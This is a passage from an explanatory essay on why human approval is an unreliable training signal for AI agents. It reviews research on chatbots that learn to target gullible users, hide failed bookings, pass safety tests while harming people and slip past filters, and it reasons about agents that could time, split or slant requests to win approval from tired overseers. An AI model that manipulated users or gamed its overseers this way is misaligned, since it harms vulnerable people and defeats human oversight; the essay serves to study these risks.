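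They also removed the notes and gave both groups identical opening messages, so that the chatbot could learn who was gameable only from the user's next reply. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. It had learned to tell them apart, but made many mistakes.

How good does a cue have to be when gameable users are rare? Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by $g$ if the user is gameable and lowers it by $l$ if not, and the chatbot's probability that the user is gameable is $p$. The harmful reply has the higher expected rating when

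$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{l}{g}.$$

When 2% of users are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49. If $g$ and $l$ are equal, the cue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. A description that appears only in gameable users' notes easily meets that threshold. The chatbot's reading of a single reply probably would not, though some replies would reveal more than the average one. The chatbot treated gameable users harmfully 3.75 times as often as the others, and evidence of that strength would raise the odds only to about 1 to 13. The 2% result therefore depends heavily on the notes. A small group of gameable users is enough to attract targeting if something clearly identifies them. Real notes may be less clear, but a commercial assistant with a memory may have months of conversations to draw on.

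Williams and colleagues also asked one of the trained chatbots to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. In a rarer case, its stated aim was to keep a drug user dependent on the chatbot. They called such justifications "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do, but warned that the written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

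### Clean test scores and filters that backfired

A company that trained such a chatbot would probably run standard safety tests before releasing it. Williams and colleagues reported scores on three of these tests in the version of their paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025. Two tested for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. One of these measured how far the model's answers to quiz questions shifted when the user hinted at an answer, and the other measured how its feedback on a piece of work changed when the user gave an opinion of it. The third test measured the chance that at least one of 25 completions of a sentence would be toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

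| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

When every user was gameable, two of the three test scores got noticeably worse. When 2% were gameable, the trained chatbot scored slightly better than the original. None of the tests contained notes about a gullible user, so nothing in them would have set off the harmful behaviour. Checking real conversations would help only if the company looked at individual cases. A random sample of 100 users would include at least one gameable user 87% of the time, but the average conversation in it would still look fine.

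For the last row of the table, the researchers tried to prevent the problem by mixing examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it produced the best test scores of all. A company that relied on these tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

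The second remedy was to use another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. Williams and colleagues tried giving the filter a plain instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't seem to work.

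In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and was worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested that he try a trailer first, without ever mentioning the error. The filter model had access to the error, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deceptive, but it let many such conversations through.

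This again selects for the approver's mistakes, with the filter as a second approver. Each round rewarded conversations that pleased the user and passed the filter, including those with faults the filter missed. Therapy-talk is harder to explain this way. There the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on borderline ones that had passed, which surprised Williams and colleagues.

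### Selection or influence?

The storage agent can leave nineteen heads alone and ask only the twentieth, but the chatbot has to answer whoever writes to it, so it selects the reply each kind of user gets instead. This is the uneven push from the first section, since only people who would reward a bad answer receive one. It also has little effect on the average rating. If the ratings of 2% of users rose from 4 to 9, the overall average would rise by 0.1.

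Therapy-talk is the clearest case of selection. These conversations ended after a single reply, so the rating could not depend on anything that happened to the user later. The gameable users were already inclined to reward encouragement, and the chatbot only had to recognize them. Its advice might also lead a user back to drugs, but that harm did not help it get the thumbs-up. Political-questions is similar, because the chatbot infers the user's opinion and repeats it.

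The other two settings show influence. In booking-assistance, the chatbot gets a good rating by giving the user a false belief, and in action-advice, by changing what the user does. (Both tactics emerged through selection during training, as they can in a search over drafts.) Williams and colleagues called all of this "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering" because they thought the chatbot exploited existing flaws in how people give feedback without lastingly changing their preferences. They conceded that it could be described mathematically as either.

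### Evidence from larger models and real users

The experiment has limits. The users were language models, usually the same 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers were training. The booking tool always failed, and in action-advice the harmful step always turned out pleasantly. Another model wrote the gameable users' vulnerability into their notes. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are still small by current standards. The researchers aimed to show that such targeting can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They also noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These cases suggest a link, but they are too few to show that the training was the cause.

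A direct replication would mean training chatbots on real people's ratings and checking whether the most vulnerable got worse advice, which Williams and colleagues expected to be costly and possibly unethical. But companies do train on real users' feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta using the heart emoji that users could attach to a reply. They built a reward model to predict these "Love" reactions from a million examples, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each. Giving the Love reward a small weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%.

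Both versions scored worse on the helpfulness and safety reward models than the version trained without hearts. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, and over-optimization could make it repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues also found that the Love reward model sometimes penalized proper refusals, because users rarely send a heart when the chatbot refuses a request.

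Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, mostly in conversations about personal writing, recommendations or bonding with the AI. The company was therefore learning from a small, self-selected group of users. A 28% increase from that rate is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. It's impossible to tell from the overall rate whether those extra hearts came from users who were better served or from a few who were easy to please.

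*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving conversational models already in use, gives a more specific reason for concern. It trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. These predictions agreed well with the ordinary preference model when used to compare chatbots, but the paper judged them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the kind of conversation without assessing the reply. The reward model also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier. In the storage example, the agent would learn which heads are in a good mood and nothing about the files. *CharacterFlywheel* kept the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking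 candidate replies.

Newer models can also target vulnerable people without any training on approval, if the company that deploys them gives them a sales goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant. They recorded which of two options each model recommended without a sales goal, then told it to get the customer to choose the other one. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money was choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without the goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With the goal, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

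To separate exploitation from ordinary salesmanship, Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as exploitative only if it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure, not if it argued from the merits of the options. They also paired each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. This control serves part of the same purpose as the reversed request, because it shows whether the assistant is targeting the weakness or would use anything the customer tells it.

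Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or financial strain. Across the nine open models, openly instructing the model to sell raised exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. But it raised exploitation by 3.4 points less for customers who said they didn't understand the subject than for those who claimed to know it. Of the four weaknesses tested, low knowledge is the closest to the gullibility in Williams's notes, so the customers whom models target may not be the ones we would expect. Models used flattery and appeals to authority with customers who had low knowledge, and promises of relief with those in distress.

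The customers were synthetic, the conversations lasted a single turn, and nobody measured whether anyone would have given in. But the results help explain why filters can fail. On a test set where half of the sales pushes were exploitative, language models without special training judged the replies correctly at most 62% of the time on average, compared with 79% for small detectors trained for the task. The targeting isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.4-mini exploited poorer customers less than richer ones, and GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

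## What is a yes worth from someone tired, hurried or overloaded?

The storage agent can also choose when to ask. Suppose a department head reads requests carefully at nine in the morning, but by six in the evening she has dealt with sixty of them and has a train to catch. She now judges the same request less well, even though she believes nothing false about the files. If the director has only checked her morning decisions, that record will be a poor guide to her evening ones.

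This is extremal Goodhart, and the relation that breaks down is the one between the head's yes and the merit of a deletion.

### How a good track record can mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of extremal Goodhart. In one, *model insufficiency*, someone infers too simple a relation from a narrow range of cases. For example, a straight line can fit a gentle curve well over a short stretch but miss it badly further along.

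For example, suppose the head misses a serious fault in a request of $L$ pages with probability $0.02 + 0.002L^2$. The director checks requests of one, two and three pages and finds miss rates of 2.2%, 2.8% and 3.8%. A straight line through these points predicts a miss rate of about 17% for a request of twenty pages. The true rate is 82%. The same formula holds at twenty pages as at three, so the error comes from the director's use of a straight line, which is too simple a rule.

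The other form is a *change of regime*, in which the relation itself changes past some point. This may happen when the head stops reading requests and starts clicking "allow" to clear them.

The difference affects what the director can learn from ordinary conditions. With enough data on short requests, she could see that the miss rate rises faster from two pages to three than from one to two. But data from the mornings, however plentiful, wouldn't show her what the head does after the head stops reading. Fatigue, time pressure and strong emotion could each impair judgment gradually or suddenly. A tired head may judge a little worse every hour, or may give up all at once at five o'clock.

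### A head who doesn't always read

A simple model of the second form has two regimes. The head reads a request with probability $r$, and otherwise says yes without reading it. When she reads, she approves a share $a$ of acceptable requests and a share $b$ of unacceptable ones. The evidential weight of her yes is then

$$W = \frac{1 - r(1-a)}{1 - r(1-b)} = 1 + \frac{r(a-b)}{1 - r(1-b)}.$$

The table is based on the head from the first section, who approves 93% of acceptable requests and 31% of unacceptable ones when she reads them. The last column again assumes equal numbers of both kinds.

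| Share of requests she reads | Yes to acceptable requests | Yes to unacceptable requests | Evidential weight | Chance that an approved request is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93% | 31% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 50% | 97% | 65% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 20% | 99% | 86% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 10% | 99% | 93% | 1.07 | 52% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

As $r$ falls towards zero, the weight of a yes approaches 1, and expertise can't make up for the lost attention. If a judge makes no mistakes on the requests she reads, her yes has a weight of $1/(1-r)$. When she reads only half of them, that weight is 2, which is less than the weight of a yes from the mediocre head who reads everything.

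Unlike approvals, refusals only happen when the head reads the request, so the probability of a refusal is $r(1-b)$ for an unacceptable request and $r(1-a)$ for an acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second cancels $r$, so this head is about ten times as likely to refuse an unacceptable request as an acceptable one, however seldom she reads. The director can therefore still trust a badly overworked head's refusals when her approvals have become worthless.

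The weight also falls to 1 if $a = b$, even when $r$ is 1. This happens when the material is too long or complex to check. For example, the head reads every line of a script that deletes files but cannot tell whether it is safe.

In the model, someone who doesn't read says yes. A paid rater comparing two answers has no such default. If he picks at random when he is too tired to read, his choices still slightly favour the better answer on average, and a reward model trained on enough of them can learn the right order. If he picks the longer answer when tired, his choices bias the reward model toward length, as a lasting preference for longer answers would.

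### Permission prompts in Claude Code

By default, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result *approval fatigue*, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users then accepted 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, put the figure at 97%.

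A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading. Most of the commands were probably safe, and if 97 out of 100 are harmless, a careful reader should approve those 97. Finding out whether people would notice a harmful command requires showing them one.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would approve a clearly dangerous command. It hired them through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study, and they worked in a dedicated test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a single permission prompt displayed such a command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

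Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Auto mode*, in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused.

These figures give a rough weight for a yes. If we treat the ordinary prompts as acceptable requests, users approved 97% of them, and testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones:

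$$W \approx \frac{0.97}{0.864} \approx 1.12.$$

If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a yes would lower the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to about 0.9%. The same calculation gives about 1.17 early in a session and 1.02 after 50 prompts.

The 97% describes real users at work and the 86.4% describes hired testers, but even if the testers had approved every ordinary prompt, the weight of their yes would have been at most 1/0.864, or about 1.16. A refusal was much more informative, because testers refused dangerous commands about 4.5 times as often as users refused ordinary ones. This fits the two-regime model.

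Fatigue seems to explain only part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The later drop in refusals may also have another cause. Testers who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point.

### How far the study can be trusted

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 14. The study compared auto mode with the manual review it replaced. That motive is a reason for caution about the comparison, though the testers' poor performance also reflects badly on a safeguard Anthropic had been shipping.

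A more serious problem is that the testers were not working on their own code. Someone who approves a destructive command in a throwaway environment has little to lose and may be acting sensibly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 82% of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions said they were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

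People also approve harmful actions on their own projects. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%, but the difference doesn't show which method is safer, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

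Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is written in ordinary language and appears before the work begins, so it may be easier to judge and change. But a user may reject a plan only because they want to change one step. Anthropic didn't insert any dangerous plans, so nobody knows how often users would approve one.

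Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands. In the model, this kind of standing approval has an $r$ of zero for every later request it covers.

### What people say about their own attention

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, though 77% said they check more carefully when the agent requests permission to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 practitioners, one of whom complained that the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

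Anthropic's testers caught one in seven of the planted commands. If half of them had read their prompts carefully and recognized danger, they would have caught about half. The comparison is rough because the survey covered different people, but it suggests either that people overestimate how carefully they read or that reading a prompt often isn't enough.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents had misused files or could have done so. The user's review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for anyone to judge the request. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. People are more likely to post about failures than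 about uneventful sessions, so these counts don't show how often approval fails. They do show that a more attentive user would not always have helped.

Deliberate supervision can fail as well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

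### A night without sleep

Experiments on people that don't involve AI agents can distinguish impaired judgement from failure to read. In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues tested 88 undergraduates at Michigan State University. The students did computer tasks in the laboratory and were repeatedly warned that pressing the Escape key could destroy valuable data. About a week later they came back for a night, and half slept for eight hours while the other half stayed awake under supervision. The researchers did not assign students to groups entirely at random, because they wanted to keep the gap between visits equal.

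In the morning, each student received a written summary of their time in the laboratory, which falsely stated that they had pressed the Escape key on the first visit. The researchers asked the students to confirm the summary by typing their names. If a student refused, the researchers asked once more.

| | Signed after one request | Signed after one or two requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rested (44 students) | 18% | 39% |
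| Sleep-deprived (44 students) | 50% | 68% |

The sleepless students were nearly three times as likely to sign at the first request. (In terms of odds, the difference was a factor of 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 11.8, so the true size of the effect is quite uncertain.)

Frenda and colleagues did not ask anyone to sign a true statement, so we can't calculate how much a signature was worth as evidence. We can calculate an upper limit, because at most 100% of people would sign a true statement. After one request, the weight of a signature is at most 5.5 from a rested student and at most 2 from a sleepless one. After two requests, the limits fall to 2.6 and 1.5. A quarter of the rested students who had refused gave in when the researchers simply asked again, which a software agent can easily do.

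Most of the students had read what they signed. Only two failed a check that they were reading and understanding the materials, and excluding those two changed none of the results. Frenda and colleagues suggest that sleep loss makes it harder to foresee consequences, restrain impulses and resist suggestion. In the two-regime model, this would mean that fatigue raises $b$, the rate at which someone approves bad requests after reading them, as well as lowering $r$.

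However, a sleepless night is much harsher than a long afternoon of prompts, and the students didn't know what would happen to them if they signed. In their review, *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, Krizan and Curran (2024) call the experimental evidence on false confessions preliminary and say researchers have not yet established how extreme the fatigue must be.

Krizan and Curran also note that people who have lost sleep have limited insight into how impaired they are, so a director may not be able to count on tired heads to excuse themselves. Self-reports are still of some use. In the confession experiment, students who gave their sleepiness one of the top two ratings on a seven-point scale had 4.5 times the odds of signing, whichever group they were in.

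### Saying yes because refusing is hard

Merit also requires that the approver be free to refuse, and people can lose much of that freedom even when no one threatens them. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019), an experimenter asked each student, before what seemed to be the real study, to unlock their phone and hand it over so that the experimenter could take it out of the room and "check for some things". Of 103 students, 100 complied. In another group that only imagined the request, 28% said they would comply and 14% thought a reasonable person would.

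In a second experiment, Sommers and Bohns told some students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment. Of these students, 83% complied, compared with 90% of those who weren't told. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 50 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Most of those who heard the statement understood it, since 81% of people in the notified groups said afterwards that they could have refused without penalty. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply because of social pressure, not merely because they lack information.

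It is less clear that these students would have refused on reflection. They had some reason to trust a university laboratory, and people who imagine a request may misjudge what they would want. Better evidence comes from the second experiment, where 17 of the 91 students who handed over an unlocked phone said that a reasonable person would not have done so. Roughly a fifth of those who complied therefore seem to have acted against their own judgement.

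The results also suggest that third parties may overestimate how free someone felt to refuse. Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars during six months of 2006, and all but three agreed. Sommers and Bohns asked people online to guess what percentage had agreed, with a payment for coming close, and the average guess was 65%. A director who reads a log of approvals may make the same mistake about her department heads. The experiments involved a person in the room, though, and a dialogue box probably exerts less pressure. An agent that writes like a colleague and mentions that everyone else has already approved may exert more pressure than a dialogue box but less than a person in the room.

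### Questions nobody has faced before

Sleep can restore a tired person's judgement. In a 2018 essay, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the computer engineer Wei Dai described a harder case. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be different, since people developed their judgement in a limited range of situations. Even a well-meaning AI system could give people new powers or put them in new situations so quickly that their values no longer led to sensible judgements. And if it searched for whatever people like most, it might find options that appeal to them only because of a flaw in their judgement.

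Suppose the agent proposes to delete every old contract and keep a language model trained on them to answer questions about their contents. The head is rested, has all afternoon and understands the proposal. But none of her past decisions resembles this one, so the director has no evidence about how well she judges proposals like this.

This also challenges the idea of merit. If a head says yes when she is tired, the director can ask her again the next morning and treat the second answer as the better one. But if the question is unfamiliar, even her considered answer when rested may be in doubt, and asking again would produce the same answer.

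Wei Dai's argument rests on an analogy with machine learning, and one reply is that people are not much like image classifiers, which give an answer for any input. A person can notice that a question is strange and ask for time, consult others or refuse to decide. This protection depends on the question feeling strange, and the agent can word the proposal as another routine clean-up. The experiments on sleep and permission prompts don't test the argument, because they concern judgements that people can usually make well.

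### Would an agent wait for a tired approver?

Anthropic's study and the sleep experiment show that people in certain states approve things they should refuse. The claim that an agent rewarded for approval would learn to wait for those states or cause them goes beyond these findings.

Suppose the head reads every request in the morning and approves every request unread in the evening. By waiting until evening, the agent raises the chance of a yes by 7 percentage points for an acceptable deletion and by 69 points for an unacceptable one. If delay carries a moderate penalty, the agent does best to wait only with the unacceptable ones. It can do this by predicting which requests the head would probably refuse if she read them, without judging whether the deletions are bad. She then approves 93% of the acceptable deletions and all of the unacceptable ones, so $W$ falls to 0.93 and her yes is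 weak evidence *against* a deletion.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general pattern in which a principal rewards an agent for a high proxy value, and the agent's search then pushes the system into the extreme region where the proxy fails. They model how this could happen but don't report a case of it.

People who want a yes do take advantage of exhaustion. Frenda and colleagues cite a US Senate committee's finding that the Central Intelligence Agency routinely kept detainees awake for up to a week to assist in interrogations. They also cite research in which most known false confessions followed more than 12 hours of questioning. But police will inevitably question some tired people even when they aren't using fatigue as a tactic, because nearly a third of recorded crimes against persons in the United States take place between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., as Krizan and Curran point out.

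The evidence about AI agents is more indirect. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to target users by a cue as arbitrary as a favourite colour, and an agent could use the time of day or the number of prompts a user had already answered in the same way. The reward models in *CharacterFlywheel* relied too heavily on how satisfied a user had recently seemed, which is a passing state. But neither paper examined fatigue. In Anthropic's study, the experimenters arranged for the dangerous command to appear, so the results don't show when an agent would choose to ask.

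An agent could also tire its approver without having learned to do so, by asking permission for every small step. Training might then reinforce the habit if the approver accepted later requests more readily. Anthropic's figures suggest that moving a dangerous command from early in a session to after the fiftieth prompt would raise its chance of approval from about 83% to about 95%. The gain is modest because approvers accept most of these commands early on anyway.

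Users approve 61% of plans and 97% of individual prompts, so an agent could get approval more often by splitting a plan into separate requests. Plans and prompts differ in content, so the gap probably overstates how much splitting alone would help. Still, someone who would refuse a plan to empty an archive might approve the same deletion one folder at a time.

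## How can an agent win approval by changing what people believe or want?

An agent that waits until evening to ask takes advantage of a state the department head would have been in anyway. It could also influence her directly by telling her that the files are duplicates, winning her over with small favours, or persuading her over several weeks that old records are clutter. This is causal Goodhart, because the agent makes her approval more likely without changing how good or bad the deletion is.

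### From the files to the yes

A chain of causes normally connects the merit of a deletion to the approval in the log. Whether the deletion is a good idea depends on what the files contain and who still needs them. The head gets some of these facts from the request, the folder listing or her own memory, and forms a belief about what the deletion will do. She compares that with what she wants and answers, and the software records her answer. The record is evidence about the files only if every step preserves the differences between good and bad deletions.

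Manheim and Garrabrant describe three kinds of intervention that break such a chain. One acts on a *shared cause* of the goal and the proxy, such as trust. A head who trusts the agent tells it which folders still matter, so its proposals improve, and she also approves them more readily. Good deletions and quick approvals therefore tend to go together across the company. If the agent does small favours for every head until they all trust it completely, its proposals may improve a little, but quick approvals no longer show which heads have worked closely with it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, after which the scores on two tests probably predict each other less well. They note that the result can still be better than before, though a stronger intervention may do less good than a moderate one.

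The agent can also act on an *intermediary*, a variable on the path from goal to proxy, such as the head's belief. If the agent always tells her that a verified backup exists, and she believes it, she will think every deletion is harmless. Her approval then doesn't depend on a deletion's merit, so its evidential weight is 1.

In *metric manipulation*, the agent changes only the record. It might log 48 hours of silence as a yes. If the head answers only half of her requests, the weight of a logged yes falls from 3 to 1.5, just as it does when she reads only half of them. Defaults on official forms can have a similar effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions that changing the default on organ-donor forms greatly increases registrations, because people tend to leave defaults alone. Such a policy may save many lives, but a registration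 that required no action is weak evidence of what the person wants.

This can happen even if the director misunderstood nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to using a model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills. The model may be accurate when the builders consult it, but a large wind farm slows the wind.

### When a changed belief improves the evidence

Informing someone is a causal intervention too. Suppose the head wrongly thinks the tax office could still ask for the files, and the agent shows her the rule under which it can't. She says yes because the agent changed her mind, and her yes is better evidence than the no she would have given otherwise. So the fact that the agent caused a yes isn't enough reason to object to it.

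A better criterion compares the effect on good and bad requests. Let $p_a$ and $p_u$ be the head's approval rates for acceptable and unacceptable requests, and let $p_a'$ and $p_u'$ be the rates once the agent adds its messages. The weight of a yes rises exactly when

$$\frac{p_a'}{p_a} > \frac{p_u'}{p_u}.$$

The head from the earlier examples approves 93% of acceptable requests and 31% of unacceptable ones, which gives her approval a weight of 3. If the agent attaches the retention rule only when it applies and warns her when it doesn't, she might approve 97% of acceptable requests and 10% of unacceptable ones, and the weight would rise to nearly 10. If the agent always tells her that the rule applies, the effect is like that of smoother wording, and the weight might fall to 1.4.

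The criterion applies to the agent's habits, because a single message has no approval rates. To judge a single message, the director can ask what the agent would have sent if the deletion had been a bad one. If it would have sent the same message, the head's change of mind is no evidence about the deletion, but if it would have sent a warning, her approval is stronger evidence than before.

### Three true facts

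The criterion matters most for statements that are true but selective. Suppose ten facts are relevant to each deletion, such as when someone last opened the folder and whether its contracts have expired. Each fact independently has a 70% chance of favouring deletion if the deletion is acceptable and a 30% chance if it isn't. The request has room for three of these facts.

If the agent picks three facts at random and they all favour deletion, their combined weight is $(0.7/0.3)^3$, or about 12.7. Starting from even odds, the head should be 93% confident that the deletion is acceptable. If the agent instead searches all ten facts for three that favour deletion, it will find them for 99.8% of acceptable deletions and 62% of unacceptable ones. The combined weight of the three is then only about 1.6, and the head should be 62% confident. With a hundred facts to search, the agent would almost always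 find three, so reading them should hardly change her mind.

The head may read the same three true sentences in each case, so checking their accuracy wouldn't help. She could discount them if she knew how the agent had chosen them, but a request doesn't normally include the facts the agent left out.

An agent that summarizes a folder has to leave most of it out, because nobody would read a request that contained everything. If the agent always reports the three facts most likely to change the head's decision, whether or not they favor approval, its request for a bad deletion will begin with the customer who has an open claim. A request whose worst fact is a missing folder description is then good evidence that the deletion is safe. So selective truth passes the test only if the agent selects facts for their importance, rather than to get the answer it wants.

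### Looking good to someone who sees only part of the work

An agent trained on approval can learn to hide things even if nobody designed it to. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards when the human judge sees only part of what the agent does. The judge uses observations, such as a log file, to form a belief about what happened. Let $G$ be the true value of a course of events, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value the judge would expect given what she saw. Standard training treats her choices as if she had seen everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, it therefore favours the behaviour with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, which may not have the highest average $G$.

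Suppose the storage agent has to move a folder to a cheaper archive, and half of such moves fail and damage some files. A success is worth 6 to the head, and a failure she hears about is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, because nobody repairs the files. The log shows every success, and it shows every failure unless the agent suppresses the error message. When the head sees an empty log, she thinks it equally likely that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0, or that it hid a failure, so she values an empty log at −2.5.

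| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the head |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −2.5 |
| Tries and reports errors | 1 | 1 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.75 |

Training on the head's choices would teach the agent to hide errors. When she sees an error message, she knows she has lost 4, but an empty log could mean success. Honest reporting would look better to her only if she were more than 80% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where the judge overestimates the agent's results by more, and the results look better to her, than if the agent had behaved in the truly best way.

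Scepticism can also make the agent's behaviour worse. Suppose instead that moves always succeed and that successes no longer appear in the log. The agent can add a long report, but the head doesn't want to read it, so adding it lowers the value of a success from 6 to 5. Without a report, she sees an empty log whether the agent moved the folder or did nothing. If she thinks these equally likely, she values an empty log at 3 and a success with a report at 5, so the agent learns to write the unwanted reports. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which the agent makes its work worse in order to correct an underestimate of it.

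More trust doesn't solve the problem. If the head is 90% sure that an empty log means success, an empty log looks worth 5.4 and the agent stops writing reports. But the agent would look just as good if it left the folder where it was. If moving the folder carried any chance of a visible failure, doing nothing would look strictly better. In a similar simulation of installing software, Lang and colleagues found that agents switched from producing long logs to skipping the installation as the judge's trust in an empty log increased.

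They proved that at least one of these two faults must appear whenever the behaviour that looks best and the truly best behaviour come apart, provided that each state of the world always produces the same observation. The proof is short. Let $E^+$ be the judge's average overestimate and $E^-$ her average underestimate. Then

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + E^+ - E^-.$$

The behaviour that looks best has a higher apparent value than the truly best behaviour, but a lower true value. Its $E^+ - E^-$ must therefore be larger, so its $E^+$ is higher, its $E^-$ is lower, or both.

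In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan interviewed Emmons, who co-wrote the paper and illustrated both faults with his childhood. When his parents told him to clean the house and he wanted to play, he could sweep the dirt under the couch, or carry his broom through the living room so that they would see it while they were trying to watch television. Emmons said the definitions deliberately don't depend on what an agent knows about the judge's beliefs, since it can learn either habit by trial and error. Filan suggested that someone worried about what an agent is doing might partly welcome overjustification. By the criterion above he is right, because approval given after a full report is better evidence, even if the report wastes an hour.

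If developers knew exactly what a judge would believe after each observation, they could correct for those beliefs. This correction produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where standard training failed. In the fourth, the judge's choices didn't contain enough information to work out what she wanted.

### Does training on approval teach models to mislead?

Some judges could check everything but don't have time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model learns to please such judges. They used one model with 7 billion parameters for questions about long passages and another for programming problems. For each question about a passage, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice.

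Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. The task-specific model imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the general model learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

They then recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. They earned more money for correct judgements. Nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

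| | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate | Upper limit on the weight of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
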